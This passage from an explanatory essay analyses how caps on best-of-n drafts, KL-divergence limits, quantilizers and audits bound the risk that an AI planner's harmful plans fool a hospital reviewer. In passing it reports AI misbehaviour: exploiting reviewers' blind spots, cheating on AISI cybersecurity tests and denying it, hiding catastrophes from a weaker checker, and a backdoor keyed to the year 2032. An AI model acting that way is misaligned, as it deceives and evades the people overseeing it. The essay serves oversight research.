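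The bound can be much too high. Russo and Zou give a case in which the analyst uses one estimate purely as a random number to decide which of the others to report. The mutual information is as large as possible, yet there is no bias, because the first estimate is unrelated to the reported estimate's error. The hospital would also have to estimate σ, which requires plans whose true values are known.

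A more serious limitation for plan review is that the bound covers only errors the planner couldn't have predicted before the first answer. If the AI can already predict that reviewers will overrate plans without the allergy conversion, it can leave the conversion out of its first draft and get too high a mark without using any of the budget.

### Selection already in the base distribution

Developers usually train an AI on human approval before anyone asks it for a plan, so it can learn what reviewers like. Everything it drafts afterwards reflects that earlier selection, but the candidate count and the KL divergence leave it out because both start from zero after the training.

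Suppose a developer repeatedly has the hospital's AI write 64 drafts and trains it to imitate the one the reviewer scores highest in each batch. If the imitation is perfect, a single draft from the new AI scores as well as the best of 64 from the old one. When the hospital then picks the best of 64 new drafts, the result is equivalent to picking the best of 4,096 old ones.

| Rounds of best-of-64 | KL divergence counted from the latest planner (nats) | Equivalent number of original drafts | KL divergence counted from the original planner (nats) |
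|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 64 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 4,096 | 7.32 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 262,144 | 11.48 |

The hospital would stay within a cap of 64 drafts every time. The new base distribution would also include the harmful plans that the earlier rounds favored, which matters for any guarantee based on that distribution.

Adding up the logged figures gives too low a total, since two rounds of 3.17 nats make 6.35 and the true distance is 7.32. In their analysis of repeated training, Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of the KL divergence adds up across rounds, which would give 12.7 nats here, far too high. They based this assumption on how KL divergence grew during reinforcement learning, and it evidently doesn't hold for imitation of best-of-n winners. Getting the right total requires measuring it from the original planner or knowing exactly what happened in each round.

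The earlier approval usually came from other people, perhaps contractors who compared chatbot answers and never saw a hospital plan. Their preferences matter to the extent that the hospital's reviewer shares them. The reviewer and the earlier raters probably don't share a mistake about allergy records, but they probably do share a taste for confident, well-organized writing, which could help a bad plan as much as a good one.

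Measuring KL divergence from the model as it was before any training on approval includes more of the pressure on reviewers, but it also includes a great deal of harmless divergence that has nothing to do with them. Such a model often continues a text instead of answering the request, so much of its divergence from a finished assistant comes from learning to write a plan at all.

### What a log of search would have to record

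To measure how hard its AI had searched, a hospital would need a log of the plans sent to the reviewer, the drafts the AI discarded, and the options it raised and dropped in its reasoning. The hospital would also need to know the rule for choosing the winning plan, because picking at random from the ten best applies less selection pressure than always taking the top one.

The most important entries in the log are probably the AI's contacts with the reviewer, and each should record what the AI submitted, what answer it got, and what it changed as a result. "Approved" and two pages of comments both count as one round, but they reveal very different amounts about the reviewer. The log should also include contacts with anything that stands in for the reviewer. If the AI can call a model judge trained on the reviewer's past marks, it can go through thousands of rounds before the reviewer sees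 a plan.

The developer has to provide some of the record, because the hospital can't tell from the drafts which approval scores the developer used in training, who supplied them, or how many rounds there were. The hospital would need to know at least whether its own reviewer's past marks were among those scores, since the AI would learn that reviewer's particular mistakes from them.

Software outside the planner should keep the log, because the AI's own account of how it reached a plan isn't a substitute. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a set of AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Even a careful log will miss options that the AI weighed without writing them down, so it gives only a lower bound on how much the AI searched.

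## What a cap guarantees about rare harmful plans

A cap on drafts can limit how often a search turns up a plan that the AI would hardly ever write otherwise. The cap can't improve the reviewer's judgment, but the limit holds even if such a plan fools the reviewer every time.

Suppose a fraction p of the AI's unselected plans are harmful in a way that the one-page summary hides, and that these plans always get the highest marks. The hospital then carries out a harmful plan whenever at least one of its n drafts is harmful. Each draft is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives

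$$P(\text{harmful plan wins}) = 1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

The bound np is the average number of harmful drafts in the pool, and the chance of drafting at least one can't be higher than that.

| Share of drafts that are harmful (p) | 4 drafts | 64 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0004% | 0.0064% | 0.1% |

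The bound holds for any reviewer, because a reviewer can only choose a plan that the AI has drafted. The risk is highest when the reviewer's marks always favor harmful plans, and the table gives the risk in that case. If the marks are unrelated to the hidden harm, selection leaves the risk at p.

The cap only helps with harms that are already rare. If 1 in 10 of the AI's plans leaves out the allergy notes and looks better as a result, choosing among even four drafts raises the risk from 10% to 34%. To address that, the hospital needs a better summary or a checklist.

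*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) gives the intuition with random numbers from a standard bell curve. It puts the chance that one number exceeds 4 at about 0.006%, but that figure also counts numbers below −4, and the correct chance is about 0.003%. It puts the chance that the largest of a great many numbers exceeds 4 at close to 100%. That chance is 0.2% with 64 numbers, 27% with 10,000 and 96% with 100,000.

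A second example in the post shows how a long search magnifies a tiny bias. In it, a search draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. The top of the range is 0.002 further away than the bottom, so the winner is more likely to be near 1 than near 0. The chance that it is near 1 is about 51% with 10 numbers, 56% with 64, and 93% with 1,000. Garrabrant concludes that AI safety needs some of a mathematician's precision, because strong optimization can bring out flaws that ordinary evidence would never reveal. A cap is an alternative, since it keeps the search short enough for ordinary evidence to be useful.

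### The quantilizer's guarantee

Harmful plans differ in how much damage they do, and the same argument covers average damage. Jessica Taylor proved this for quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose each plan x has a hidden cost c(x) that is never negative. A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base distribution π₀, so

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,c(x)$$

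In an example from MIRI's *New paper*, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of options does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as sampling from the base distribution would. For best-of-n, the limit is n times as much. If an unselected hospital plan does $1,000 of hidden damage on average, the best of 64 does at most $64,000 on average.

Taylor also showed that no rule with the same guarantee gets a higher average score. Suppose the hospital knows the average hidden cost but not which plans carry it. The whole cost could fall on the plan that the selection rule favors most, so a rule that makes one plan 100 times likelier could multiply the cost by 100. To guarantee that the cost is multiplied by at most 64, the rule must make no plan more than 64 times likelier. The rule with the highest average score within that limit makes the top-scoring plans 64 times likelier, starting from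 the best, until their probabilities add up to 1. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/64.

Picking at random from the best ten of 640 drafts, as Sriraman and Block suggest, comes close to this. The pool contains 640p harmful drafts on average, but each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the risk of picking a harmful draft is still at most 64p. A rule that capped only the number of drafts, at 64, would forbid this search, although the search's worst-case risk is no higher than that of best-of-64.

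### Hidden gains can spoil it

Costs that are never negative are an important assumption. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without it. Carey treats a plan's true value as its score plus a hidden part, which can be a loss or a gain. The hidden part averages at least −k over the base distribution, and no plan has a hidden gain above c. A quantilizer's average true value can then fall short of its average score by at most

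$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

The second term is needed because hidden gains can offset hidden losses in the average. Suppose 63 out of 64 plans are one point better than they look and the remaining plan is 63 points worse. The hidden parts average zero, so a plan drawn at random is worth, on average, what its score suggests. If the bad plan also has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 1/64 picks it every time and loses 63 points, the largest loss the formula allows. The guarantee holds only if hidden gains have a limit.

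Carey also considers the opposite case, in which hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains don't. Quantilizing is then no longer the best choice, because either taking the top-scoring plan or skipping selection always has a better guarantee. If the worst hidden fault wastes a day's work, the hospital can take the top-scoring plan and know that it will lose no more than a day. If a day is too much, it can skip selection and accept the average hidden loss. When neither gains nor losses have a limit, only unselected plans come with any guarantee.

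A hospital should assess harms separately from benefits. The np bound does this because it limits how often a harmful plan is selected, regardless of any unexpected benefits from other plans. But someone has to define harm beforehand.

Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean and fall over. Quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% did much better at hopping than plain imitation of the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations,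 so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

### Why a KL cap is much weaker

A cap on KL divergence doesn't limit how much likelier any particular plan becomes. To see how much this matters, sort all plans into harmful and harmless. If selection raises the probability of a harmful plan from p to r, the KL divergence is at least

$$r\ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$$

Changing the relative probabilities of plans within the harmful or harmless group can only add to this figure. A method that makes every harmful plan more likely by the same factor, and every harmless plan less likely by another shared factor, uses exactly this much.

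Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats. Suppose a sampled plan has a one-in-a-million chance p of being harmful, and another method with the same divergence chooses a harmful plan with probability r. At r = 27.2%, r ln(r/p) is 3.40 and (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) is −0.23, which add up to 3.17. The other method could therefore choose a harmful plan about 27% of the time, while best-of-64 does so at most 0.0064% of the time.

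| Share of drafts that are harmful (p) | Highest risk, best-of-64 | Highest risk, any method with 3.17 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 56% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0064% | 27% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000064% | 18% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0000000064% | 13% |

Making harmful plans a thousand times rarer cuts the risk from best-of-64 by a factor of about a thousand, but barely changes the risk a KL cap allows, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier each plan has become. When harmful plans reach a probability of 27%, they have become about 270,000 times likelier, but the natural logarithm of 270,000 is only 12.5, and it has a weight of only 27% in the average.

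To guarantee the same 0.0064% by KL divergence alone, the hospital would have to tighten its KL cap to 0.0002 nats. Even a looser target of 1% would require a cap of 0.08 nats. Choosing the better of two drafts already uses 0.19 nats, so for harms this rare, a KL cap strict enough to be useful would forbid all selection.

No search over 64 drafts could reach 27%, but reinforcement learning might if training found a harmful plan and rewarded it. Two developers who both report 3 nats may therefore offer very different levels of safety.

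Capping the density ratio of a trained planner instead is difficult in practice. The harmless training that fixed 20 word choices in every plan makes each remaining text about a million times more likely, so a cap of 64 on the ratio for exact texts would rule out that training. Ideally the cap would apply to plans grouped by what they do, but it is hard to add up the probabilities of all the texts that describe the same plan.

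The density ratio is easier to control with soft best-of-n, which makes the final choice partly random. Its KL divergence is at most the logarithm of a quantity that also limits the ratio. For 64 drafts, a temperature of 0.5 and scores between 0 and 1, that quantity is 6.7, so the risk of choosing a harmful plan is at most 6.7p instead of 64p. The factor stays below 7.4 however many drafts the AI writes at that temperature. The drawback is that the hospital's chosen plans score lower on average.

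### How many drafts to audit

The np bound is useful only to someone who knows roughly how large p is. To keep the risk under 1% with 64 drafts, the hospital needs np below 0.01, so fewer than 1 in 6,400 of the AI's plans can be harmful.

Auditors could check this by examining unselected drafts in full instead of reading summaries. If 1 draft in 6,400 were harmful, the chance that N audits would find nothing is (1 − 1/6,400)ᴺ, which drops to 5% at about 19,200 audits. If auditors find no harmful drafts among that many, they can conclude with 95% confidence that p is low enough. In general, the number of audits needed is about 3n divided by the acceptable risk, where 3 approximates ln 20. If the auditors find one harmful draft, they need about 30,400 audits in total to support the same claim.

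At an hour per audit, 19,200 audits would take one person about ten years. Two other options require less work, and comparing them with the 19,200 audits shows what those audits are useful for.

The hospital could rehearse by running 300 complete searches on realistic requests, with the reviewer picking the best of 64 drafts each time, and auditing only the 300 winners. If none is harmful, the risk per search is below 1% with 95% confidence. The AI still has to write 19,200 drafts and the reviewer has to mark them all, but the auditors' work shrinks by a factor of 64. However, the result applies only to that reviewer, marking the same way and choosing from 64 drafts. The larger audit covers any reviewer and any selection rule, tested or not, that makes no plan more than 64 times likelier.

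Or the hospital could audit each winning plan before carrying it out. If a full audit takes an hour, this is better than spending ten years auditing plans that nobody will use. Auditing drafts in advance makes sense mainly when a full audit is too slow for a real decision, for example because it requires a weeks-long trial move on a copy of the database.

### Auditors who miss what reviewers miss

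These figures hold only if auditors recognize every harmful plan they see. If they recognize only half, the hospital needs twice as many audits, and no number of audits will catch a kind of harmful plan that auditors never recognize.

The harmful plans in question are ones that fool reviewers, so an auditor with the same training and the same blind spot will pass them too. If nobody on the staff knows that the new system can't read free-text allergies, a thorough reading of the full plan won't reveal the problem, and 19,200 clean audits would show only that the auditors agree with the reviewer. The hospital could measure its auditors by planting known faults in some drafts and counting how many they find, but this works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

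The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, raises the same problem for AI auditors in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. It imagines a weaker but trusted AI checking a stronger one's actions for catastrophes. The weaker AI could have more time, question the stronger one about each part of its plan and run separate experiments. If it had even a small chance of catching each catastrophe, the risk would still show up in the estimates. But if the stronger AI knows of catastrophic actions that the checker has no chance of recognizing, it can choose those and look harmless. False alarms can also outnumber the real cases and hide the difference between a safe system and a dangerous one.

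The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to tell whether an action looks good because it is good or because the AI chose it to look good. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the center has mostly set the work aside for now.

### Estimating risks too small to sample

For harms as rare as one in a million, a clean audit would need about three million drafts. Researchers are looking for ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples, a problem called *low-probability estimation*.

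One approach uses knowledge of a system's structure. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the separate conditions takes about three million samples, whereas seeing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. This estimate depends heavily on independence, though. If the same cause produced all three conditions, the true probability could be one in a million.

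Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on very small models. In place of a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was one particular token, such as "tree". According to Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, the chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The researchers found the true probabilities by running the models billions of times, which is practical only for toy models.

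*Importance sampling* gave the best results. It draws inputs from a distribution where the rare event is more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence of that input counts for a thousandth as much. A method based on the model's internal activations came second, also beating plain sampling. It split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so that n samples stood in for n² possible ones.

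That ranking depended on adjusting each method's answers using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and so estimated their probability as zero. Anyone who set a cap from that estimate would conclude that unlimited search was safe.

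Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It measures how close each activation is to producing the target token, discards those below a first threshold, generates new ones near the survivors, then raises the threshold and repeats. If about one in ten passes each of six thresholds, the estimate is one in a million, yet no step has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. The method was usually more accurate than the recombination method, which tended to overestimate, but the recombination method did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. It is probably also the better choice for setting a cap, since an overestimate of p makes the cap stricter than necessary, while an underestimate makes it unsafe.

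For a hospital, the most relevant work concerns full answers from ordinary language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers per question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in all of thousands of drafts.

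Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each question. They made a less safe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, collected answers from that version and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. A hospital could try this by pushing its AI toward careless plans. The hospital would still need a judge that recognizes the harm, and the altered model would have to produce the kinds of harm that matter.

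So far, estimates that avoid sampling exist only for much simpler networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers, their method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. But the networks were untrained, with random weights. Hilton expects trained models to be much harder, because an estimator has to find and use all the structure learned in training. A planner also writes thousands of words and may run programs, so a method for a single prediction step would have to extend to the whole process.

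Hilton's example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032 shows why researchers still want methods that could find the date check inside the network. Without one, auditors would have to write documents that convince the model it is 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies. A hospital whose AI behaves well on old requests has a smaller version of this problem, because a clean audit covers only the conditions under which the AI wrote the audited drafts.

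### Many decisions

Small risks add up over many decisions. If each decision independently has a risk r of producing a harmful plan, the chance of at least one in T decisions is 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ. At a risk of 1% per decision, this chance reaches 63% after 100 decisions. With n = 64 drafts per decision and p = one in a million, the risk per decision is 0.0064%, and the chance of at least one harmful plan is 6% after 1,000 decisions and 47% after 10,000. Even if the decisions are not independent, this chance is never more than Tnp.

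Companies that serve the public make such choices on a far larger scale. Angell and colleagues note that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, would produce one a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%; a footnote in the paper treats it as 100%.)

The risk also varies from one request to another. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of request, of which 999 never produce a harmful draft and the last produces one in 10 drafts. Averaged over all requests, p is only 1 in 10,000, so the average risk with 64 drafts is below 0.64%. But for the last kind, a search will almost certainly choose a harmful plan. An audit therefore has to cover the mix of requests that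 the AI will actually get. Even if the average risk is low, nearly every plan chosen for one department could be harmful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate the risk from the worst requests before anyone has sent them. They measured how likely each of a few hundred test queries was to produce a given harmful output, fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a related test of the single worst query, the estimate was too low 34% of the time. Because the permitted number of drafts is inversely proportional to p, an estimate ten times too low would allow ten times too many drafts. The method also assumes that future requests come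 from the same distribution as the test queries.

### Plans built from capped steps

Risk can grow much faster when the AI builds a plan step by step and the reviewer picks the best of n options at each step. If one bad step does harm by itself, the total risk is at most the sum of the bounds for each step. With ten steps, 64 options per step and a p of one in a million at each step, the total risk is at most 0.064%.

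Selecting at every step can make harm that comes from a combination of steps far more likely. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and at each one the AI proposes a shortcut 1 time in 10. Any nine shortcuts are harmless, but all ten together leave the hospital without a working backup. Without selection, the probability that a plan contains all ten is 1 in 10 billion. If the reviewer slightly prefers the shortcut and picks the best of 64 options at each step, each step has a 99.9% chance of using the shortcut, and the finished plan contains all ten about 99% of the time. If the reviewer instead picks from 64 whole plans, the probability is at most 6.4 in a billion.

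Every step stayed within the cap of 64, but ten steps can make a whole plan up to 64¹⁰ times likelier, or about a billion billion times. To keep the whole plan within a factor of 64, each step could use a factor of only about 1.5, and even choosing between two options allows a factor of 2. The reviewer could use soft selection with a temperature of about 2.4, but that would hardly be selection at all. It is better for the AI to write whole plans and the reviewer to choose once. In its account of Taylor's paper, MIRI warns of a related weakness, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

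### When a cap on drafts is a usable budget

A hospital that wants the total risk over T decisions to stay below R, and has N clean audits, can allow n drafts per decision as long as

$$n\,T \le \frac{R\,N}{3}$$

With R at 1% and 19,200 clean audits, the right-hand side is 64, so the hospital can generate 64 drafts in total. It can use them all for one decision, use 16 for each of four decisions, or make 64 decisions with one draft each and no selection. To generate more, it needs more audits or a higher tolerance for risk. Using 64 drafts in each of 100 decisions at the same total risk would take 1.92 million audits.

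The drafts in this budget must be whole plans and must account for all the selection. If the AI also searches in its reasoning or revises its plans after feedback, the count of drafts is too low. The audited drafts must come from the planner the hospital uses, since a new version can have a different p. They must also answer requests like the hospital's, and the auditors must be able to recognize the harm.

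The budget applies only to harm that the hospital has defined in advance. It doesn't show that the winning plan is good. Whether it is depends on what the reviewer knows, and if good plans are rare, 64 drafts may not contain one.

These conditions are easiest to meet for harms that a machine can test for. Software could carry out thousands of draft plans on a copy of the hospital's database and compare the allergy records before and after. If the test is quick, the hospital should also run it on every winning plan, because that protects the hospital more directly than a cap does. The cap is most useful when the test is too slow to run before each decision but the hospital can run it on enough drafts in advance.
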